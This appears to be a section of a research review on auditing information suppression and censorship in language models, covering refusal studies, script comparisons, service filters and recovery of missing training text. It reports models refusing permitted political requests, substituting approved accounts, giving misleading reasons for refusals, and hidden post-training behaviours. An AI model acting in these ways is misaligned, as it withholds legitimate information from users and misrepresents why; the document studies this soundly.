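As in a corpus search, the auditor chooses events from sources that the censor doesn't control and matches each one with a harmless event from the same region, since the model may know little about the region as a whole. Before questioning the model, the auditor lists the facts that a good answer about each event should include. Without this list, the auditor could easily accept a fluent answer and overlook what it leaves out.

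*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, using a simpler control than matched events. The study asked the model to comment on 646 topics as social issues "in China", then asked again without naming a country. This keeps the topic the same, although the second request lets the model talk about somewhere else.

The questions shouldn't give away the facts. "What happened in the town that May?" tests knowledge better than "Why did soldiers fire on the strikers?", because a model can answer the second by repeating the facts in it. Translating a question can change its meaning. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in 112 combinations of language and script, and warns that its automatic checks can't establish that the translations mean the same thing.

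Auditors should record a model's name and how they accessed it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through its developer's service but answered all 20 through another company's. Six of the refused questions were about the video game company Nintendo, whose annual report contains nothing politically sensitive.

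Each question needs to be asked several times because a model's answers vary partly at random. According to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), the Chinese model Qwen3 usually gave false answers about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, but occasionally gave true ones. If a model gives the true account one time in five, asking once will miss it 80% of the time, and asking ten times will miss it about 11% of the time.

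The same researchers counted how many known facts each answer stated and how many it contradicted. An auditor can also count the facts each answer left out. These invented averages, for events with ten listed facts each, show why counting omissions matters.

| | Stated correctly | Contradicted | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed protest | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Matched accident | 7 | 1 | 2 |

An auditor who counted only false statements would find no difference between the two events. Auditors need to count refusals separately, because a model may refuse to give facts it has learned.

 

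### The same question in two scripts

In the most detailed audit of Western models, Ahmed and colleagues compared answers to prompts in Simplified and Traditional Chinese. A prompt can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but the model receives different character codes. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. The researchers therefore expected more of the Simplified training text to be sanitised, and looked for signs of this in the answers.

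Between November 2024 and January 2025, researchers gave seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta prompts of the form "Tell me about [subject]". They ran each prompt ten times in each script.

| Subjects | Number | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Censored keywords | 582 | Blocklists from the Chinese internet |
| Dissidents | 500 | A random sample from a US commission's database of political prisoners |
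| Chosen subjects | 65 | The researchers' own list on politics, religion and the United States |
| Control nouns | 491 | Random English nouns, without any that seemed political |

For example, when asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese characters, ChatGPT described their language, festivals and music, and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When asked in Traditional characters, it described surveillance, mass detention camps and accusations of genocide. Someone who read only the first answer would have no reason to suspect that it had left these out.

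Ahmed and colleagues compared the answers on four measures. They counted refusals, used a sentiment program to score how opinionated the answers were, and trained word embeddings on the answers to see how closely the subjects were associated with approving or disapproving adjectives. They also built a classifier that estimates whether a text resembles sanitised Chinese writing.

The researchers trained the classifier to tell Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles, which it did almost perfectly. When they tried it on news, it labelled 93% of 3,007 state media articles as censored and 87% of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* as uncensored, an overall accuracy of 91%. This shows that it learned more than the house style of two encyclopedias. But state media and *The New York Times* also differ in tone and choice of subject, so the classifier may be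 recognising official prose rather than the absence of particular facts.

The results were mixed. The table shows how many of the seven models differed significantly between scripts, based on the study's published tests for the Chinese prompts.

| Measure | Sensitive subjects | Control nouns | Sensitive subjects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different number of refusals | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Less opinionated in Simplified | 4 | 2 | 2 |
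| More often classified as censored in Simplified | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Weaker links to opinionated adjectives in Simplified | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Overall, the models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850), the opposite of what censorship would suggest. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for 1,727 of the 1,985 extra refusals, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often in Simplified. Ahmed and colleagues counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias. That criterion seems too broad, especially since sexual subjects produced the most refusals.

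The classifier also gave a reversed result for Anthropic's two Claude models, labelling almost none of their answers in Simplified Chinese as censored but a substantial share of their answers in Traditional Chinese.

### What the comparison can attribute to censorship

Ahmed and colleagues argue that censorship is the likely cause because they found far more differences on sensitive subjects than on the control nouns. This holds for the Chinese prompts, where 17 of the 28 tests were significant for sensitive subjects and eight for the control nouns. When they asked the questions in English and told the models to answer in one script or the other, the control nouns differed almost as often, with 13 significant tests compared with 15 for sensitive subjects.

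Counting significant results is a poor way to compare the two groups. There were 1,147 sensitive subjects and 491 nouns, and a larger sample can make a smaller difference significant. Subtracting the difference between scripts on nouns from the difference on sensitive subjects would be better. Suppose the classifier labels as censored 50% of Simplified answers and 35% of Traditional answers on sensitive subjects, and 30% and 25% on nouns. The scripts differ by 15 percentage points on sensitive subjects and five on nouns, which leaves ten points that the general difference between the scripts doesn't explain.

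Even those ten points might not come from censorship. People in Taiwan would probably write about the Communist Party differently from people in Beijing without any censorship. Random nouns can't control for this, because few people have political views about them. Political subjects that neither government has much reason to censor, such as a Brazilian election, would make a stronger control.

The comparison could also miss some effects of censorship. If there is no good account of an event in either script, the two answers will look alike. Text in one script can influence answers in the other, as it did in Waight and colleagues' training experiment.

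The study is therefore good evidence that the choice of script changes how some models discuss sensitive subjects. It is weaker evidence of what those models know, because none of the four measures compares answers with a list of facts.

### Two accounts of 500 events

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with written accounts. Its dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, covers 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. Each event has a factual narrative based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist narrative that a government or political movement has promoted. The factual narrative of the 1957 Kyshtym disaster describes an explosion in a Soviet nuclear waste tank that contaminated villages in the Urals. In the revisionist narrative, it was a small industrial accident and the reports of radiation were rumours.

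The researchers used a language model to write a prompt about each event for 11 settings, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. They gave all 5,500 prompts to five mid-sized models. Three other language models judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual narrative. In a second round, the prompts pushed for the revisionist version. The table shows the share of answers that the judges did not consider factual.

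| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts pushing the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The second column of figures is weak evidence of gaps in training data, because a model that can give an accurate account can still write a false one on request. The neutral prompts are more useful. Only 0.8% to 4.2% of the non-factual answers to these, depending on the model, endorsed the revisionist version outright. Omission and euphemism were much more common, and made up 54.5% of the non-factual answers for GPT-4.1 mini. Ortu and colleagues give the example of describing a state-caused famine as "agricultural difficulties".

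Some of these omissions may reflect the format. Social media posts and museum labels were among the worst settings, and a 280-character post has little room for detail. Results were better for textbook chapters and fact checks. But the model that wrote the prompts had seen the factual narrative, so a fact-check prompt may have contained some of the facts that the tested model then repeated.

The results by country suggest that both obscurity and suppression affect how accurately models answer. Across 50 events in Guinea, 38.4% of answers were not factual, compared with 12.2% for 76 events in Russia and the Soviet Union and 11.4% for 75 in Germany. Soviet censorship was severe, but historians have since written extensively about what it hid. Ortu and colleagues suggest that a shortage of good English sources may make errors more likely. Their dataset has no harmless events from the same countries,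 so it can't show how often the models would be wrong about Guinean history that nobody tried to distort.

The scores also don't distinguish ignorance from revisionism. In one test, the model had to write a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, but the prompt didn't name Kyshtym. The model described a burst dam that swept away villages and killed hundreds of people. This is wrong, but it isn't the Soviet government's story either. The model may have lacked information about Kyshtym, or may not have connected the prompt with it.

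### Russian models and Ukrainian history

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested models from Russia as well as from China and the West. It analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models about 2,371 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, most often refused to answer questions about people born in Russia, and had very high refusal rates in Russian.

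The study scored refusals and omissions separately. Baidu's model seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures, but its English answers tended to leave out more than most models' did, so an audit that counted only refusals would have made it look open. However, its answers were also shorter on average, and the study did not adjust for length.

*High-Risk Memories?* (2026) examines what three early chatbots told users about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. The chatbots were less accurate about specific episodes of the Holocaust than about the Holocaust in general, and tended to do worst on atrocities against Ukrainians. None of ChatGPT's answers in Ukrainian about these atrocities was fully correct, and only about 10% of Bing Chat's were.

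These results don't show that anyone suppressed the missing history. Bing Chat seemed to have trouble understanding questions in Ukrainian, and there may have been little Ukrainian text about some of the events. The chatbots tested are several generations old, so current models may do much better.

### What 2026 models are willing to write

Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *InfoOps Bench*. In July 2026 they asked models to write social media posts based on 50 harmless political claims and 50 well-documented claims critical of China, including that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The table shows how often six of the models wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

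| Model | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2 also comes from a Chinese developer, Z.ai, so a model's country of origin does not reliably predict its behavior. Part of Kimi K3's drop came from a filter outside the model, in its developer's service, which blocked 55 of the 200 requests about the critical claims.

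The harmless claims make this a well-controlled test of whether a model will write the post, but it doesn't test knowledge, because the request itself states the fact. A model could write the post even if its training data never mentioned Tiananmen Square, or refuse even if the data included thousands of accounts.

### Repeating an audit over time

An audit describes a model on the day of the test, and developers can change their models or filters without telling anyone. To track such changes, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman. It prompts models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages, starts a new round every two weeks and publishes the results on a website. The pages cover 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 20 from research on Chinese censorship.

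Overall, the models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the requests. On the topics sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused about 31%, GPT-4.1 4.9% and GPT-5 0.4%. These figures count only explicit refusals and leave out cases where a model substitutes a different text, which are harder for a user to notice. For example, when asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek once replied with a text calling the island an "inalienable part of China".

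The monitoring also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion. Dai and colleagues note that a ceasefire in Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion pills were in the news, but they can't show that either influenced the changes.

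Each topic has only about ten pages, so two new refusals can raise its refusal rate by 20 percentage points. To see whether chance explained the changes, Dai and colleagues ran several of the abortion prompts another 100 times each on GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused the second page in the regular rounds. It never refused a control page about skilled workers. The increase was probably real, but a single request per round was misleading for at least one page.

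Like InfoOps Bench, AI Watchman supplies the text, so it can't show what a model failed to learn. But it can help explain why an answer is missing. Models don't usually lose facts within two weeks, so a sudden change suggests a new filter or further training rather than a gap in the original corpus.

Regular monitoring is affordable for a few models but not for many. One round cost about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. Repeating every request 100 times would raise the GPT-5 cost to between $15,000 and $21,000.

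### Deciding what an answer should contain

An auditor can find an omission only by comparing the answer with something more complete. Noels and colleagues had no independent list of facts, so they used agreement among the models. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid answer mentioned that a politician had committed a certain crime, they counted it as an omission when a model didn't mention it. This works when one model differs from the rest. If censorship has removed the crime from the text that all the developers use, none of the models will mention it and the method won't detect the omission.

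The models also rarely agreed about figures born in China, where agreement would have been most useful. They agreed on at least one accusation for only nine of these 57 figures, compared with 102 of the 408 born elsewhere in developing Asia. Most of the models were Western, so using agreement as the standard may also have been unfair to the non-Western models.

A judge can compare an answer with a written reference narrative even if the judge's own training data lacked the event. But the judge is unlikely to notice that an answer omits a fact if the reference omits it too. Ortu and colleagues also told their judges to overlook missing dates, places and other secondary details if the answer made the main event and those responsible clear. That is sensible for detecting denial, but it would hide the loss of the kind of detail that a censor may cut from a news report.

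The references can be wrong or disputed. Ortu and colleagues wrote theirs without professional historians, mostly from English-language or Western academic sources. One of their published examples is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", but its factual narrative says the campaign began in 1968. For events like the war in Peru, where careful researchers' estimates of the death toll differ by thousands, scoring against a single figure would penalise a model for giving another defensible one. A reference could instead list the range of serious estimates with their sources.

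People also need to check the language models that judge the answers. Ortu and colleagues had five people assess 30 answers, and the models' majority verdict matched the people's about 86% of the time. That is encouraging, but 30 answers are too few to show whether the judges are equally reliable for different countries, such as Guinea and Germany. One of the three judge models had also generated the prompts. A larger check should include people who know each country's history and can read its language.

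### Suppressions that nobody has listed

Audits mostly cover known suppressions. AI Watchman's 20 Chinese topics came from earlier research on censorship. Noels and colleagues included only people with a Wikipedia article in all six UN languages, which excludes anyone a government has kept out of public view.

Testing models on famous events probably makes them look better informed than they are. The Tiananmen Square killings are famous because foreign journalists reported them and survivors wrote about them abroad, so a model has many accounts to learn from. A small-town shooting reported by only one exile newsletter is a harder test. Ahmed and colleagues came closer to this with a random sample of 500 political prisoners, which includes people few outsiders have heard of, but they did not check whether the models' answers were true.

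An auditor could apply the same idea to events by drawing them at random from a large archive outside the censor's control. Suppose the auditor picks 100 protests and 100 road accidents from the files of an exile newspaper, matched by year and province. If the model can describe 12 of the protests and 14 of the accidents, it has little information about the region in general. Suppression is a more likely explanation if it can describe 45 of the accidents but still only 12 of the protests. The sample could include protests that no researcher had listed as censored, but not those that never reached the newspaper.

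## Telling ignorance from a withheld answer

If a model describes a region's road accidents but not its protests, the auditor has to find out why. The pretraining text may have contained too little about the protests for the model to learn about them. The model may have learned about them in pretraining but been taught in post-training not to discuss them. Or it may produce an answer that a filter in the chat service blocks.

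The remedy depends on the cause. A model that never learned about the protests needs text about them, either in further training or in the prompt. Training it to refuse less often would probably make matters worse, since it has nothing accurate to say and might invent something. If the model learned the facts but post-training suppresses them, adding documents to the corpus may achieve little, and the developer has to change the post-training. If the weights are public, other people can also modify the model's behavior. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups changed how DeepSeek-R1 behaves without retraining it from scratch.

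If a filter is responsible, training the model won't help, but users may be able to avoid the filter by running the same weights on another company's service. Filtering probably explains why Kimi K2.6's refusals disappeared when researchers did this. Outsiders can't make this comparison when a company keeps the weights to itself. *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out that they then can't distinguish the model's own behaviour from the filtering.

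The causes can also occur together. Someone who removes a filter may find that post-training also made the model avoid the subject, and undoing that may show that the model learned very little about it.

### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu, who recorded the false answer about Liu Xiaobo in their study, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations, shuffling the order each time, but got fewer from Baidu's Ernie Bot.

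The table gives the results for questions in Chinese, averaged where Pan and Xu ran a model at more than one setting. They did not score the accuracy of the Llama models, which sometimes replied in English.

| Model | Refused | Wholly inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | 3% | – |
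| GPT-4 | 2% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | 1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8% |

BaiChuan's low error rate is misleading because BaiChuan answered only 40% of the time, and the error rates appear to be shares of all replies, including refusals. If so, about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan gave were wholly wrong, as were about a third of DeepSeek's.

Both measures mix up ignorance and withheld answers. A program counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I do not know", so it treated honest admissions of ignorance and evasions alike. An answer counted as wholly inaccurate if it missed the key facts, whether the model had made something up or avoided the point. The accuracy scores also matched human judgements only 83% of the time, so a difference of two or three percentage points between models means little.

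The wording of an answer can help show whether a model lacks information or is withholding it. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information showed he was an activist, then added that everyone should obey the law and protect social stability. Ignorance alone would not explain the reminder about the law. But the question had called Wei a "pro-democracy activist", so the model may have reacted to that phrase without knowing anything about him.

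### Can training data explain the difference?

Pan and Xu use two comparisons to argue that training data alone can't explain the gap between Chinese and American models, but both comparisons are weaker than they look.

Models refused to answer more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored Chinese text had affected them. But this difference was much smaller than the difference between models from China and models from the United States. If gaps in Chinese text were the main problem, the models from China should have refused much less often in English.

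The argument assumes that the Chinese developers' English text was intact. If a developer removed pages about banned subjects in every language, the model would be ignorant in both Chinese and English. The language comparison is therefore evidence against censorship of the Chinese web being the only cause, but it is not evidence against filtering by the developer.

They then looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions. On these, the Chinese and American models' refusal rates were much closer, and their answers were similar in length, except for GPT-4o's, which were much longer. This is good evidence against a general lack of ability, since a weak model would do badly on these questions too.

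Pan and Xu's comparison with less sensitive questions is poor evidence against a data gap because of how they chose those questions. They picked subjects they judged less sensitive, then searched Baidu to make sure information was available. The list in their supplement includes Mao Zedong, the 1911 Revolution and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The other 115 questions include a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu and protests over lead poisoning in Jiangsu. The less sensitive subjects therefore also have more Chinese text for a model to learn from, so a data gap would produce the same result. A fairer comparison would include uncensored events as obscure as the Pantu protest, such as a fire in a village factory.

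The breakdown by subject supports Pan and Xu's explanation better. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, including the Tiananmen Square protests, and less often on local protests and other mass incidents. Foreign newspapers have written far more about Tiananmen than about Pantu. If ignorance caused most of the refusals, BaiChuan should have refused more often on the obscure events. But a developer filtering its training data would probably remove material about Tiananmen first, so this pattern doesn't rule out a gap in the data.

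Pan and Xu acknowledge that training data may still contribute to the refusals, and that an observational study of models at particular times can't establish that Chinese regulation caused them. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one from before the 2023 rules took effect. This fits their explanation, but it is only one model, and they note that its academic origins may also explain why it refused less.

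### Models with the same background

Comparing models that share much of their training makes it easier to rule out missing data. *R1dacted* (2025) gave 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 had censored to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored its replies to 1,344 of them, or about 13%. If R1 kept most of what V3 had learned, ignorance can't explain most of R1's censored replies.

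The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers selected the prompts because R1 had censored them, and R1 might have answered some of them on another try. An uncensored reply from V3 could also be wrong.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 before and after post-training. The researchers trained the earlier version on harmless text to reproduce the later version's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. The two versions then matched on other subjects too, but still differed sharply on political subjects sensitive in China. The same procedure produced no such difference for Llama 2. This suggests that Qwen's sensitivity came from post-training, although the researchers don't claim that anyone installed it on purpose. The result also doesn't show that the earlier version knew the facts.

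Censored models' answers provide more direct evidence that the models learned the suppressed facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that the models sometimes state these facts correctly.

Post-training can also hide a subject without making the model refuse. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a model family whose refusals fell to zero over three generations while its answers increasingly steered readers towards an approved account.

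### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek-R1 shows users its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* looked for subjects that appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The questions covered 646 subjects from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and, for comparison, 20 subjects unrelated to China.

The service returned no answer for 12 of the 646 subjects (1.9%), giving an error for four and an empty reply for eight. For another 72 (about 11%), the answer contained none of the keywords from the question, although the reasoning contained at least one. Neither happened with the 20 comparison subjects, even though one was internet censorship in Iran.

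The 72 cases show that R1 changed the subject, but not that it had learned the facts. The keywords came from the question, so R1 could repeat them in its reasoning without having learned anything about the event. Reasoning that included a date or a death toll missing from both the question and the answer would be much better evidence.

The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have written. On subjects about particular events, "transparency" was among the words that most often appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's. So were "dimension" and "core", which have no obvious political meaning, so some of the difference may be stylistic.

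This method can also miss suppression that already affects the reasoning. R1 censored about a quarter of the historical subjects, yet its answers on history were close to those V3 wrote from the same reasoning. The study suggests that R1 may have moved away from the question in both its reasoning and its answers. It does not establish whether the cause was filtering, biased training data or both.

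### Blocking by the chat service

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied filters outside the model. In March 2025 they asked five Chinese chat services 80 politically sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeating each question five times. They compared the data each service sent to the browser with what appeared on the screen. The table shows the share of questions that each service blocked at least once.

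| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

For most services, the language made little difference. Pan and Xu found a similar pattern in refusals, so some of what they measured could have come from filters. They queried the models through an API, which lets programs send questions, rather than through the chat websites. But the errors in the R1 audit came through DeepSeek's API, so at least one developer filtered questions there too.

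All five services could block a question before the model began to answer. Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts. This kind of block was very consistent, but an auditor can't use it to find out what the model knows.

The services could also block an answer that the model had started or even finished. When the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China was, the service sent the browser an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek and Qwen often sent nearly complete answers before withdrawing them. These blocks were much less consistent. In 349 cases, a service blocked its answer to a question at least once in five tries, but it blocked all five in only 29 of those cases. An auditor who asked once might see an ordinary answer and miss the filter.

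A withdrawn answer shows that the system produced the information, but not necessarily that the model had learned it. Ablove and colleagues left web search on, so some answers may have come from a page the service had just found.

Users may find it hard to tell a filter's block from a model's own refusal. DeepSeek's service displayed no separate warning when its filter blocked a question, and Doubao presented some of its blocks as normal replies. Doubao's low blocking rate also doesn't prove that its model answers openly, since the study measured only blocking outside the model.

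### Clues in the form of a refusal

In their study of political figures, Noels and colleagues used the form of each refusal as a clue to its origin. They assumed that error messages and identical replies to many different questions came from filters, and they attributed refusals with varied wording to the model's training.

Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned errors. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT, and occasionally Baidu's model, gave fixed replies. All the models sometimes generated their own refusals, but YandexGPT, Qwen and the French model Mistral did so most often. Russian models may therefore use both filters and training to withhold information about the same people.

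These clues are useful but not conclusive. Post-training can teach a model to repeat one sentence exactly, which would look like a filter's fixed reply. Google lets programmers switch off most of Gemini's safety filters, so the researchers tested both settings. Gemini refused far more often with the filters on, but the researchers used a different version of Gemini for each setting, so the difference may not come from the filters.

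Some of the responses that Noels and colleagues' method counted as refusals came from ignorance or confusion. Models sometimes said they did not know a person. In another case, Gemini pointed out that there were two famous men called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

The two studies also treat invented answers differently. Noels and colleagues did not count them as censorship, because a company is unlikely to train its model to make things up. Pan and Xu did count them as a sign of censorship, because a false answer makes the truth harder to find. The reply that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist would therefore be an unreliable answer under the first rule and a sign of censorship under the second, but neither rule can establish what the model had learned about him.

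### Refusing to criticise leaders

Some requests need so little knowledge that ignorance is an unlikely explanation for a refusal. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), the Oversight Board asked models for protest flyers and satirical limericks. The models refused 34% of requests for criticism in places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14% in freer places (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

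The board sent all its requests in English from an address in Australia, so there was no obvious sign that the user was subject to Thai or Chinese law. It also switched off the cloud providers' optional filters, which makes it less likely that the service blocked answers. The models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, so they weren't simply more likely to avoid discussing these governments.

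ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticising King Charles III but not one criticising the king of Thailand. Models sometimes justified such refusals by citing a general policy against criticising political leaders, although they had just criticised others. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to why it refused.

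The board could not determine the cause. Post-training may have trained the models to avoid legal risk, but pretraining could also have contributed, even if the data had no gap. A model trained on many reports of people imprisoned for insulting the Thai king might learn to treat the subject as dangerous. National law can't fully explain the refusals, because Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places.

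A developer might defend some of these refusals as ordinary safety measures, since a protest flyer could put someone in danger. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tests such a defence by removing the politics from a prompt and asking again. If the model then answers, the study treats the original refusal as a sign of political censorship. The result wouldn't show whether the censorship came from post-training or a filter.

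### Matching the evidence to a cause

For this table, the matched harmless event should also have received about as much coverage abroad as the suppressed one.

| Evidence | Likely cause | How clear |
|---|---|---|
| The service withdraws an answer that it has begun to send | Service filter | Clear |
| The same version of a model refuses on one service and answers on another | Service filter | Fairly clear |
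| A model refuses, but another with the same pretraining answers accurately | Post-training or a filter | Fairly clear that the fact was in the data |
| Without web search, a model sometimes states a fact that the question did not contain, and at other times denies it | Post-training | Fairly clear |
| A model tries to answer but does badly on both the suppressed event and the matched one | Never learned | Fairly clear |
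| A model does badly only on the suppressed event, and its corpus contains almost no accounts of it | Never learned | Fairly clear |
| The service rejects the question before the model can answer | Service filter | Ambiguous: the model may or may not know the answer |
| A model says that it doesn't know | Never learned, or post-training | Ambiguous |
| A model invents an answer | Never learned, or post-training | Ambiguous |
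| A fluent answer leaves out the main facts | Never learned, or post-training | Ambiguous |
| Many different questions receive an identical refusal | Service filter, or a phrase learned in post-training | Ambiguous |
| A refusal disappears when the auditor removes the politics from the question | Post-training or a filter | Ambiguous |
| A closed model refuses and the service reports no error | Any of the three | Ambiguous |

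## Restoring missing material and marking what cannot be restored

If a model never learned about an event, the developer has to find text about it. An archive may hold an exact copy of a deleted web page, but the contents of a burned file may survive only in a clerk's memory or be lost entirely.

### Finding text that survives

The easiest pages to restore are those that someone copied before they disappeared, such as the Justice Department's press releases that Lawfare recovered. Some archives specialise in deleted material. China Digital Times, an independent news organisation founded in 2003, republishes articles that have vanished from the Chinese internet. *R1dacted* collected 1,965 of these articles, each with its title, date, subject labels and original address. The editors can only save what they notice in time, so their archive probably has more from well-known writers than from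 village message boards.

Foreign and exile newspapers often carry reports that censors removed at home. But a model trained on a fact in one language may be unable to use it in another. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as what a fictional company sells, and added documents about them to the training text of bilingual models. In a small English–Arabic model, training on a fact once in the other language helped only 0.9% as much as training on it once in the language of the question. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. At those rates, 40 foreign reports would help the small model less than half as much as one report in the user's language, and the larger model about twice as much.

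Gaber and colleagues traced much of the poor transfer of facts between languages to a lack of shared tokens. When they trained a model on two copies of English with no tokens in common, facts learned in one copy did not carry over to the other. This may explain why Waight and colleagues' scripted Chinese news had the most effect on answers in writing systems that share many of its characters. Today's leading models are far larger and may transfer more, but a developer would be wise to translate recovered reports into every language people are likely to use to ask about the event.

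Other material exists only on paper. The 10,000 wills in the Dutch National Archives are a small part of what survives from the Dutch East India Company's settlements. According to Luthra and colleagues, archives in Jakarta hold a much larger set of wills and the papers of 111 notaries, which fill about 1,160 metres of shelving. The notaries had to serve everyone, including enslaved people, and most of the people in their papers belonged to the Asian underclass. Luthra and colleagues also point to the historian Marjoleine Kars, who studied 900 testimonies that Dutch interrogators took from enslaved people after a 1763 revolt in the colony of Berbice. These people spoke under pressure, but their testimonies describe personal experiences that other records leave out.

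Such papers may not reach a model even after they are scanned, because handwriting recognition software makes enough mistakes that a quality filter might reject the transcripts as garbled text. The developer may have to exempt them from the filter.

If no document survives, witnesses may still be able to describe what happened. Training documents made from interviews should include the interviewer's questions, because an answer such as "yes, for two years" can't be understood without the question. Cherukuri and colleagues removed the questions from their interviews with Japanese Americans, which suited their purpose of labelling the narrators' sentences by theme and sentiment. Such labels could help a developer find testimony on a missing subject. On 558 sentences that people had labelled, the best model's F1 score was about 89% for themes and 83% for sentiment. The researchers note that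 Japanese American narrators may express emotion in a subdued way, which a model could mistake for neutrality.

### Provenance and consent

Before adding a recovered text, the developer should record where it came from, who saved it and when, and who has held it since. If two archives have copies, comparing them may reveal a later edit, and the developer can keep both versions with their dates. The developer should also trace reprints to their source, so that ten copies of an exile newspaper's report aren't mistaken for ten independent accounts. A government that wants to discredit an exile archive could plant a forgery in it, so a sensational document with only one known copy needs more checking than a routine one.

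Consent is harder to establish because a missing page looks the same whether a censor or its author deleted it. Someone may have taken down an old post about a protest to avoid arrest, and restoring it could expose them. People who gave an interview to a community archive did not necessarily agree to let a company train a model on it. The developer can ask the archive what its interviewees agreed to, remove names where the facts don't depend on them, and leave out anything a community has chosen to keep to itself.

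If an owner might later withdraw permission, it is safer to keep the text in a searchable collection, where the developer can delete it, than to train a model on it.

### Reweighting the training mix

If some documents about an event survive, the simplest remedy is to show them to the model more often. This needs no new text, and it can correct the balance between critical and official accounts if the developer knows roughly how likely each kind was to survive. It can't restore a fact that none of the surviving documents contain.

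Repeating training text does little harm to a model's general ability. *BeyondWeb* (2025) compares a model trained on 20 billion different tokens with one trained twice on half of them. The first averaged 46.2% on standard tests and the second 45.5%. A developer who restores a few thousand events would repeat far less text than that.

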